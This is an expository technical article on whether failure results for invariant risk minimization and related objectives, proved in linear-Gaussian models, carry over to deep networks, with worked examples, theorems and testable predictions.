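# Do failure results for invariance objectives in linear-Gaussian models carry over to deep networks?

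## Invariance objectives and the question of transfer

Invariance objectives are training objectives for data that come from several sources, such as several hospitals. They penalize a model for relying on relationships between input and label that differ between sources. The hope is that relationships that hold in all the training sources will also hold in new ones. The best-known invariance objective is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

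Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that IRM can keep the relationships it should discard unless there are many training sources. Most proofs of this kind concern small models with Gaussian (bell-curve) features, linear predictors and unlimited data. IRM was intended for deep networks, which learn their own features, are far from linear and train on finite datasets. A deep network may therefore not fail when the small model predicts failure, or may fail for a different reason.

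### Shortcuts and environments

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". They also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations mislabeled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen, although the mix of species was similar.

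Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the general phenomenon its usual name. A shortcut is a decision rule, such as identifying cows by the grass around them, that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their medical example, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token visible in the image. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. Large vision-language models have the problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) is a benchmark of spurious correlations for these models, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that they may still rely on the background when the object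 is missing or unclear.

An environment is a source of training or test data with its own distribution: one hospital, one camera location, one style of image. Ordinary training ignores environments. It pools all the data and minimizes the average loss, a procedure with the name empirical risk minimization (ERM). The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

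where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $\ell$ the loss function, for example squared error. With equal amounts of data from each environment, ERM minimizes the sum of the $R_e$.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of cow pictures from two countries, one with 80% of the cows on green pasture and the other with 90%. Grass predicts "cow" in both sets, but the strength of the link differs, which hints that the link is unreliable. Pooling and shuffling the two sets removes that hint.

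A predictor can be split into two parts, $f = w \circ \Phi$. The featurizer $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and the last layer $w$ is a linear classifier (or linear regression) on those features. In a deep network, nearly all the layers belong to the featurizer.

### A regression with three variables

The example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to motivate IRM is small enough to solve by hand. It is a structural equation model, meaning a set of equations that give each variable in terms of others plus noise:

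$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and every intervention produces a new environment. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression then gives these coefficients:

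| Regression | General formula | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ on $X_1$ alone | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ on $X_2$ alone | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $Y$ on both: weight of $X_1$ | $1/(\sigma^2 + 1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| $Y$ on both: weight of $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + 1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. When both variables are available, $X_2$ gets $\sigma^2$ times the weight of $X_1$, because $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1, while $X_1$ differs from it by noise of variance $\sigma^2$. $X_2$ is therefore the better predictor, but its usefulness depends on the environment.

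ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the rule $\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$. Its mean squared error is about 0.92 in one environment and 0.96 in the other. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ does much worse on the training data, with errors of 10 and 20. But if an intervention fixes $X_2$ at one million, which Arjovsky and colleagues allow, the error of the ERM rule rises to roughly $9 \times 10^{11}$, while the error of $\hat{Y} = X_1$ does not change. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only one whose worst error stays finite over all the environments they allow.

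In the later theory, $X_2$ is an environmental feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes with the environment. An invariant feature has the same joint distribution with the label in every environment. $X_1$ does not quite meet this definition, because its variance and the noise in $Y$ both change. But the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is the same in every environment, and IRM uses only this weaker property.

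### The three formulas

IRM looks for features on which one last layer is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum runs over the training environments, and $\bar{w}$ is any last layer that could replace $w$. A featurizer that outputs only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint, since the best last layer is 1 in both environments. A featurizer that outputs both variables violates it, because the best weights are (0.091, 0.909) in one environment and (0.048, 0.952) in the other.

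Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole very hard to solve for a network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, and the last layer is reduced to a dummy multiplier $w$ fixed at 1.0. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if the predictor's output were scaled slightly. If the gradient is zero in every environment, then 1.0 is the best multiplier in all of them, for the usual convex losses. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

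In the three-variable example, the penalty is zero for $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and about 0.34 in each environment for the ERM rule, or 0.69 in total. The summed errors are 30 for $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and 1.9 for the ERM rule, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 41 before $\hat{Y} = X_1$ scores better. With only one environment, infinitely many linear rules have zero penalty, including the ordinary regression on both variables. Adding the second leaves only $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and the useless $\hat{Y} = 0$, which the ordinary loss term eliminates. Much of the linear theory extends this count of zero-penalty rules to more dimensions.

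Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler objective, V-REx:

$$\min_{f} \ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

This objective penalizes the variance of the risk across the $m$ training environments. With $\beta = 0$ it is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows the variance penalty dominates. The idea is that a predictor that relies on a shortcut will do better in environments where the shortcut is stronger, so unequal risks suggest that it is using one.

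That reasoning fails when some environments are noisier than others, as in the three-variable example. The good rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. The ERM rule has risks of 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance of about 0.0004, so V-REx prefers this shortcut at every value of $\beta$. Krueger and colleagues themselves report that V-REx did poorly in their linear-Gaussian tests when the noise in $Y$ varied by environment, while IRM did well. V-REx does better than IRM in other settings, for instance when the distribution of inputs also shifts. A failure result for one invariance objective therefore does not necessarily hold for another, even before deep networks are considered.

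### Why the theory is linear and Gaussian

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a classification model that many later papers build on. The label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, the invariant features $z_c$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in each direction, and the environmental features $z_e$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The parameters $\eta$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change. In the linear version of the model, the input $x$ is a linear mixture of $z_c$ and $z_e$ from which one can recover both.

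The attraction is that one can write the best classifier down. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the label is $+1$ given the invariant features are

$$\frac{2\,\mu_c^{\top} z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

which is linear in $z_c$. This is the optimal invariant predictor, the best one that uses all the invariant features and nothing else. The best weights on the environmental features have the same form, $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, and they move with the environment. To find out whether a shortcut can satisfy the IRM constraint, one asks whether some combination of environmental features has the same best weights in every training environment. That is a question about systems of linear equations, and linear algebra answers it exactly. For most other distributions there is no such formula.

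With finite data, a method can fail because its objective is wrong or because the sample is too small, and it is hard to tell which. Infinite samples remove the second possibility and so, as Rosenfeld and colleagues put it, "isolate the behavior of the objectives themselves".

The same choices leave out much of what happens in a real network. In the linear model, the invariant features are already present in the input as fixed directions, and the featurizer only has to select them. A network has to build its features from pixels or words, and it may learn to detect grass sooner and better than cows. The linear theorems describe the best solution of an objective, but gradient descent need not reach it, and among solutions that fit equally well it tends to favor some over others (its implicit bias). A large network can also fit every training example, which never happens with infinite noisy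 data. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, acknowledge this trade-off. They study a few simple features to separate the effect of the objective from feature discovery, optimization and the choice of model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes a similar point about deep learning theory in general, noting that a theorem for networks whose features barely change in training may explain why training converges but not how features form.

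### Three degrees of transfer

A failure result from the linear-Gaussian model can carry over to deep networks to three degrees.

1. Transfer of the outcome: the network relies on environmental features in the situations where the linear model predicts that it will.
2. Transfer of the cause: it does so through the mechanism in the proof. For the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this means that too few environments have left a shortcut that satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor.
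3. Transfer of the scaling: the failure grows and shrinks with the same quantities as in the theory, namely the number of environments, the dimension of the environmental features and, in theories with finite data, the sample size.

A deep network can easily show the same failure as a linear-Gaussian model for a different reason, because there are many ways to end up with a shortcut. Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that IRMv1 can miss the right invariance on very simple problems because its linear penalty is weaker than the full, nonlinear IRM condition. A network could fail because of this approximation in a case where full IRM would have succeeded. If a network fits every training label exactly under squared error, its loss and IRMv1 penalty are both zero whatever features it uses, so the penalty cannot discourage it from using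 a shortcut.

Even for ordinary training, people disagree about the cause of shortcut learning. One explanation is that gradient descent tends toward the widest margin between classes. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that linear networks can still learn the shortcut under a loss that limits the margin, and concludes that the margin is not the only cause.

A recent experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether the failure results carry over to deep networks. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in the inner activations of language models that marks a prompt as harmful. Its two environments were direct requests and adversarial ones, which hide the request in role-play or a hypothetical. In training, 95% of harmless prompts were direct and 95% of harmful ones were adversarial. For Gemma-2B, a linear classifier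 trained with IRM was 94.3% accurate on test data with the same pattern and 47.5% accurate when the pattern was reversed. Plain logistic regression did about the same, with 94.5% and 46.5%.

The linear theory would lead us to expect this outcome, given two environments and activations with very many dimensions. But Karlekar and colleagues suggest that the network may instead encode harmfulness differently in the two kinds of prompt, so that no single direction fully captures it. Their own method learns a shared direction and a separate correction for each environment, and the shared direction alone reached 81.5% on the reversed data. A third possible cause is that the share of harmful prompts differs sharply between the two environments, whereas the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues keeps the share of each label constant.

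Different causes of failure need different remedies. Collecting more environments should help if there are too few, but it will do little for a network that has memorized its training set or a penalty that approximates invariance too weakly. Poor performance alone is weak evidence for any particular cause, since invariance objectives have mostly done no better than ERM on standard benchmarks, and almost any theory of failure is consistent with that result.

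Testing a suspected cause requires changing it while holding everything else fixed. Tests of scaling with the number of environments need to keep the total sample size fixed, because adding environments usually adds data as well, and either could explain an improvement. Scaling with the dimension of the environmental features is harder to test, because nobody knows how to measure that dimension in a set of photographs. The clearest tests therefore use data in which the experimenter has planted the shortcut and knows its dimension in advance.

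## What the linear-Gaussian theorems prove and predict

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the best solution of the IRM objective is the optimal invariant predictor when there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise, the best solution uses a shortcut. Their proof constructs the shortcut explicitly, so a reader can work through a small example of the failure by hand and see what would have prevented it.

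### The model and the main theorem

The theorems use the classification model from the previous section, with hidden features that depend on the label $y$ and a function $f$ that combines them into the input:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have $d_c$ dimensions and the environmental features $z_e$ have $d_e$. The learner receives each example's input, label and environment, but not $z_c$ or $z_e$. There are $E$ training environments, with unlimited data from each.

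In general $f$ only has to be injective, meaning that different features never produce the same input. For the theorems in this section, $f$ and the featurizer are also linear. The featurizer's output then has the form $\Phi(x) = Az_c + Bz_e$ for some matrices $A$ and $B$, and it does not depend on $z_e$ if $B = 0$. The two classes have opposite means only to simplify the algebra.

Theorem 5.1 covers both sides of the count:

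- If $E > d_e$, and the environments are not degenerate in a sense explained below, every featurizer that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero last layer has $B = 0$.
- If $E \le d_e$, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some featurizer with $B \neq 0$ satisfies the constraint. With its best last layer, it has a lower error rate and a lower logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, than the optimal invariant predictor.

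By Corollary 5.2, the optimal invariant predictor is IRM's best solution exactly when $E > d_e$, a condition called the environment threshold.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that IRM works in the linear case with enough environments, but the number their bound requires grows with the number of parameters in the featurizer. In this model, it is more than $d_e + d_e/d_c$ at best. They called the bound pessimistic and reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They did not prove that IRM fails with too few environments, so the negative half of Theorem 5.1 was new. In a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that $E > d_e$ "seems unachievable in practice", since they expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental dimensions than available environments.

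### How a shortcut satisfies the constraint

In logistic regression, the best weight on a Gaussian feature with mean $ym$ and variance $v$ is $2m/v$, so $m$ and $v$ can both change between environments without changing the best weight, as long as they change in proportion. The proof relies on finding a combination of environmental features with this property. For $E = d_e$, the proof is as follows.

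1. Find a unit vector $p$ and a positive number $\tilde\mu$ such that $p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \tilde\mu$ in every training environment. To do this, put the means into the rows of a square matrix $M$. Because the means are linearly independent, $M$ has an inverse, and $q = M^{-1}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_E^2)^\top$ solves the equations with $\tilde\mu = 1$. Rescaling $q$ to unit length gives $p = q/\|q\|$ and $\tilde\mu = 1/\|q\|$.

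2. Use $p^\top z_e$ as a feature. Given the label, it is Gaussian with mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Its best weight is $2\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu/\sigma_e^2 = 2\tilde\mu$, which is the same in every environment.

3. Add the invariant features. Since $z_c$ and $z_e$ are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add up:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=-1)} = \frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + 2\tilde\mu\, p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

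   No coefficient depends on the environment, so one last layer is optimal everywhere and the constraint holds.

4. Compare the losses. The new predictor makes the best possible use of $z_c$ and $p^\top z_e$ together. The optimal invariant predictor leaves out $p^\top z_e$, which carries information about the label, so its loss is strictly higher.

With fewer environments than dimensions, there are fewer equations to satisfy and the rank of $B$ can rise to $d_e + 1 - E$. The extra directions in the construction are harmless because they are orthogonal to all the training means and get zero weight. More importantly, a shorter $q$ may now solve the equations, which would make $\tilde\mu$ larger and the shortcut more predictive.

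The shortcut can even do better than the invariant features when used without them. By Theorem 5.3, this happens for the error rate in every training environment where

$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \ge \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

The left inequality compares how well the shortcut and the invariant features separate the classes. The right inequality excludes only very unbalanced labels or classes that barely differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no simple formula for $\tilde\mu$, so they drew environments at random and computed it. With unit variances, it stayed close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$, and the shortcut separated the classes better than the invariant features did until $E$ reached roughly $d_e - d_c$. With 100 environmental dimensions and 10 invariant ones, that threshold would be about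 90 environments.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose all variances are 1, both labels are equally likely, and the data have one invariant feature, with $\mu_c = 1$, and two environmental features. The environmental means are $(2,0)$ in one training environment and $(0,2)$ in the other, so $E = d_e = 2$ and the theorem predicts failure.

The equations of step 1 are $2p_1 = \tilde\mu$ and $2p_2 = \tilde\mu$. Their solution is $p = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with $\tilde\mu = \sqrt{2}$. Along this direction both environments have the mean $\sqrt 2$, and the best weight is $2\sqrt 2$, or about 2.83, in each. The joint predictor is the sign of $2z_c + 2(z_1 + z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two environmental features. The error rates are:

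| Predictor | Training, either environment | Test mean $(-2,0)$ | Test mean $(-2,-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Shortcut alone | 7.9% | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| Both together | 4.2% | 71.8% | 95.8% |

A test mean of $(-2,0)$ reverses the correlation from the first training environment, and this alone makes the joint predictor worse than guessing.

ERM learns the same joint predictor. The two environments are mirror images, so the best linear rule for the pooled data gives $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal weight, and the sum $z_1 + z_2$ has the same distribution given the label in both environments. The linear rule with the lowest average loss therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero and raising $\lambda$ does not change the solution.

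If the training data came only from the first environment, the shortcut would be $z_1$ itself, and it would be wrong on only 2.3% of that data. Adding the second environment weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

### Which third environment helps

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, use a version of the constraint that one can draw. Write the shortcut as $u^\top z_e$ and scale $u$ so that the best weight is 2. In an environment with covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$ this requires

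$$u^\top \Sigma_e u = u^\top \mu_e,$$

which describes an ellipsoid through the origin. In the example it is a circle whose diameter runs from the origin to $\mu_e$. The circles for $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ meet at the origin, where there is no feature at all, and at $(1,1)$, which is the shortcut.

If a third environment has mean $(1,-1)$, its circle misses the point $(1,1)$. The shortcut has mean zero in that environment, so its best weight there is 0 instead of 2.83, and it violates the constraint. If the third mean is $(1,1)$ instead, the circle passes through $(1,1)$ and the shortcut still satisfies the constraint, even though there are now three environments and only two environmental dimensions. Any number of further environments with means on the line through $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ would also fail to rule out the shortcut, as long as the variances stay the same.

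This deals with one shortcut, but a featurizer might also mix invariant and environmental features in some other way. To exclude that, Rosenfeld and colleagues start from the equation for the best last layer $\beta$ on the features $Az_c + Bz_e$:

$$(\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top)\beta = 2(A\mu_c + B\mu_e).$$

The same $\beta$ has to solve it in every environment. Subtracting the equation for environment $j$ from the one for environment $i$ removes everything that involves $A$:

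$$(\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2)\,BB^\top\beta = 2B(\mu_i - \mu_j).$$

With equal variances the left side is zero, so $B$ must map every difference between two means to zero. The differences between the means $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ span the plane, so $B = 0$. If the third mean is $(1,1)$ instead, all differences are multiples of $(1,-1)$, and $B$ can keep the direction $(1,1)$.

For unequal variances, the general proof needs two conditions, which the theorem calls "not degenerate". First, no environment's mean may be an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum with weights adding up to 1). The midpoint $(1,1)$ is such a combination. Second, the variances must avoid a certain exact relation to the means. Environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet both conditions with probability one, but real environments may vary less. For example, several hospitals with the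 same scanner could easily differ in only one or two directions.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Equal variances violate the variance condition, yet the argument above still gives $B = 0$. A third environment with mean $(1,1)$ and variance 2 would also remove the shortcut, because the best weight would fall from 2.83 to 1.41. A change in noise can therefore remove the shortcut, just as a mean in a new direction can.

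Removing the shortcut lowers training accuracy. The old joint predictor errs on 28% of examples in the environment with mean $(1,-1)$, but its average error over the three environments is 12.2%, compared with 15.9% for the invariant feature. Without its constraint, IRM would therefore select the joint predictor.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. They study a related regression model, in which each environmental feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and collect the differences between environments in a matrix

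$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{i<j}(\mu_i - \mu_j)(\mu_i - \mu_j)^\top.$$

Outside exceptional cases, we can identify the invariant features from the data if $\mathcal{F}$ has full rank. In the example, $\mathcal{F}$ has rank 1 with the two original environments. Adding $(1,-1)$ raises the rank to 2, while adding $(1,1)$ instead leaves it at 1. Full rank requires at least one more environment than there are environmental dimensions, which is the environment threshold again. But Zhou and colleagues point out that fewer environments can be enough when the environmental features vary in a more limited way.

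### A limit of the data or of the objective?

In the two-environment example, no method could do better than IRM without further information, because the feature $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt 2$ cannot be distinguished from an invariant one using the training data. Given the label, its distribution is exactly the same in both environments.

If the second environment instead has a variance of 2 and everything else stays the same, the shortcut from the proof becomes $p \approx (0.45, 0.89)$. Its best weight is 1.79 in both environments, but its variance is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. IRM compares only best weights, so it does not penalize the shortcut for this difference. A method that compares variances would detect it.

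*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a method, ISR-Cov. It computes the covariance of the positive examples in each of two environments and subtracts one from the other. The contribution of the invariant features cancels, so the difference gives the environmental directions. ISR-Cov then trains an ordinary classifier on the other directions. With unlimited data, two environments with different variances are enough, however large $d_e$ is. A related method, ISR-Mean, compares only class means and needs $d_e + 1$ environments, as IRM does. ISR-Multiclass uses the means of every class, so with $k$ classes it needs about $d_e/k + 1$ environments.

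Rosenfeld and colleagues asked in their talk whether on the order of $\log d_e$ environments might suffice under the right assumptions. Chen and colleagues showed that they can. They replaced the single variance $\sigma_e^2$ with a partly random covariance matrix in each environment and matched the feature distributions of successive groups of environments, discarding some environmental directions in each round. IRM still fails in this model when $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent. In the geometric picture, the $E$ ellipsoids almost always share a point other than the origin.

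The threshold is thus partly a property of IRM, so if a network trained with IRM failed in the way the theorem predicts, that would not show that its data contained too little information. But *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different objective whose guarantee also requires $E > d_e$ and does not assume binary labels or Gaussian noise.

### What the assumptions hide

The theorems assume unlimited data, an exact constraint, a global optimum, a linear featurizer, labelled environments and a worst-case test. Deep learning departs from most of these assumptions, and each departure could either make the prediction wrong or produce the predicted failure through a different mechanism.

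With unlimited data, estimates have no sampling noise, but in a finite sample even the best weight on a truly invariant feature differs a little between environments by chance. The constraint, applied exactly, would therefore reject $z_c$ along with the shortcut, so every practical method has to tolerate some mismatch. Wang and colleagues report a similar weakness in their own method, ISR-Cov, which relies on a difference in variance between two environments. When the variances are nearly equal, sampling noise can swamp that difference. Finite data also allow a large network to fit every training example, which creates a separate way to fail.

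An exact constraint rules out small violations as well as large ones. In the example, a third mean of $(0.9, 0.9)$ would lie slightly off the line through the other two, so the argument for equal variances would still force $B = 0$. But the best weight on the shortcut would be 2.55 in the new environment and 2.83 in the others, which is close enough that the IRMv1 penalty is small. Unless $\lambda$ is large, the shortcut's lower loss can outweigh that penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) makes the more general point that when training environments are very similar and a shortcut gives a low training loss, a relaxed form of the IRMv1 constraint can accept the shortcut as invariant. In practice, more than $d_e$ environments could still be too few.

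The theorems describe the global minimum, which the training algorithm may not find. The constrained problem is non-convex, and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, calls it computationally hard in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). Rosenfeld and colleagues encountered this difficulty in an experiment on data from their own model, with $d_c = 3$ and $d_e = 6$. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the environmental features as long as their correlation with the label held. They trained with IRM on increasing numbers of environments and tested on new environments, both as drawn and with the environmental means reversed.

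Over five runs, IRM did about as well as ERM with up to six environments and much better on the reversed data with more, close to what the theorem predicts. But training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully. In some runs, IRM found the invariant solution with only six environments, one fewer than the theorem requires. They suspect that with $E = d_e$ the bad solution is a single point, which the optimizer can easily miss. So even on linear-Gaussian data, imperfect optimization can make IRM fail with enough environments or succeed with too few.

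Unlike a linear featurizer, a network can compute nonlinear functions of the input. In Theorem 6.1, which covers the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant near the training data and reverts to the ERM solution elsewhere. Linearity also gives $d_e$ a clear meaning. For photographs, the relevant number is presumably the dimension of the environmental features a network can extract, which may be much smaller than the number of pixels that change. This could explain why two environments sufficed in early experiments. Zhou and colleagues classify ColoredMNIST, a set of digit images in which color is the shortcut, as a dataset with a low-dimensional shortcut. If color amounts to one dimension, two environments exceed the threshold.

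When environments come already labelled, it is easy to overlook the choice of how to divide the data. Pooling the example's three environments and splitting the data randomly into three groups would give every group the same distribution. Every featurizer would then satisfy the constraint, and IRM would reduce to ERM. Lopez-Paz sees the lack of a general recipe for choosing environments as a central obstacle for the field. The model also requires that environments differ only in the environmental features. If the share of positive labels or the noise in the invariant features also changes, even the optimal invariant predictor can fail the constraint.

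The theorems define failure by robust error, which is a predictor's highest error over all environments the model allows. Since $\mu_e$ can be any vector, the robust error of any linear rule that gives weight to environmental features approaches 100%, however small the weight. Most test environments are less extreme. With unit variances, the joint predictor in the example beats the invariant one whenever the two coordinates of the test mean add up to more than about 0.73, and in training they add up to 2. A network could therefore learn the same shortcut as in the proof and still score better than an invariant predictor on a benchmark whose test data resemble the training data.

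### Four predictions for deep networks

1. **The environment threshold.** A network trained with IRM should rely on environmental features while $E \le d_e$ and stop once $E$ exceeds $d_e$, provided that the new environments add new directions or noise levels. If an experimenter doubles the dimension of the planted shortcut, the number of environments needed should roughly double. Environments that merely interpolate between existing ones should not help. A network that fails regardless of these numbers is failing for some other reason.

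2. **A lower training loss for the shortcut.** Below the threshold, the network's predictor should have a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses only invariant features, and it should also satisfy the IRM constraint. Both are measurable when the experimenter knows the invariant features. A high penalty would point to poor optimization or a small $\lambda$, because the shortcut in the proof has no penalty. Above the threshold, the shortcut may still have the lower loss, but it should violate the constraint.

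3. **No gain over ERM below the threshold.** This is what Rosenfeld and colleagues expect and what their experiment found, but Theorem 5.1 proves something weaker, namely that IRM's best solution is not the optimal invariant predictor. IRM and ERM coincide in the example because it is symmetric. Change the training means to $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and IRM errs on 8.4% of the training data in both environments, while ERM errs on about 2% and 11%. If the first mean then reverses to $(-3,0)$, IRM errs on 47% and ERM on about 75%. If the second reverses instead, the figures are 47% and 44%. The robust error of both approaches 100%, but a moderate advantage for IRM on a particular test set would not contradict the theorem.

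4. **The same failures for related objectives.** V-REx should also fail below the threshold when the environmental variances are equal. The shortcut from the proof then has the same risk in every environment, so its variance penalty is zero at any strength, and its loss is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor. For unequal variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues choose $p$ so that $p^\top\mu_e = \sigma_e\tilde\mu$, which equalizes the error rates, and obtain a similar result when $\tilde\mu$ is large enough. That version holds for the error rate and not for the logistic loss that networks usually minimize, so the prediction for V-REx is firmest when the noise is the same in all environments.

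## Theory for data that are nonlinear or not Gaussian

The environment threshold comes from a model with Gaussian features, a linear mixture and a linear featurizer. Several papers drop these assumptions but still assume unlimited data and perfect training. A similar threshold holds without Gaussian noise. But other data models produce failures that adding environments does not fix, and some of these failures cannot occur in the linear-Gaussian model.

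### A threshold without Gaussian noise

Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, keep the linear mixture but let the features have any distribution. They assume only that the labels and the invariant features are distributed in the same way everywhere. Their objective, MRI-v1, requires the average product of output and label, $\mathbb{E}_e[f(x)\,y]$, to be equal in all training environments. For a linear rule $f = w_c^\top z_c + w_e^\top z_e$, the invariant features contribute the same amount in every environment. Subtracting the equation for environment $j$ from the one for environment $i$ therefore leaves

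$$w_e^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_i[z_e y] - \mathbb{E}_j[z_e y]\big) = 0.$$

With more than $d_e$ environments in general position, these differences span all the environmental dimensions, so $w_e = 0$.

IRMv1 has no such guarantee here. For squared loss, its penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}_e[f(x)\,y] = \mathbb{E}_e[f(x)^2]$. Both sides can change with the environment, and the changes can cancel. In the smallest example of Huh and Baidya, the label and the two features are directions on a circle. The invariant feature points the same way as the label with probability 0.75 and in a random direction otherwise. The environmental feature does so with probability $p_e$, which is 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. The IRMv1 condition is then

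$$w_c^2 + w_e^2 + 1.5\,p_e\,w_c w_e = 0.75\,w_c + p_e\,w_e.$$

Four pairs $(w_c, w_e)$ satisfy the condition in both environments: $(0, 0)$, the invariant rule $(0.75, 0)$, and $(0.67, \pm 0.24)$. The shortcut rule $(0.67, 0.24)$ has mean squared errors of 0.26 and 0.31, against 0.44 for the invariant rule, so IRMv1 selects the shortcut. This happens even though there are two environments and only one environmental feature. A third value of $p_e$ would not help, because the condition is linear in $p_e$, so a rule that satisfies it at two values satisfies it at all of them. The damage is modest in this case, since the shortcut rule's error rises only to 0.50 when the environmental feature becomes pure noise, while the invariant rule's stays at 0.44.

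The shape of the noise does not cause the failure. The calculation uses only averages of squares and products, so jointly Gaussian variables with the same covariances would give the same four rules. The threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues does not apply here, because their theorem concerns classification and this is a regression.

### Failure with two binary features

Kamath and colleagues reduce ColoredMNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit and differs from $Y$ in 10% of cases in every environment. The second, $X_2$, represents the color and differs from $Y$ in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test time.

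The table gives each predictor's output for $X_1 = 1$. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the output, so ERM outputs $-0.45$ for $X_1 = -1$ and $X_2 = 1$. The losses are half the mean squared error, and IRMv1 has an infinitely strong penalty.

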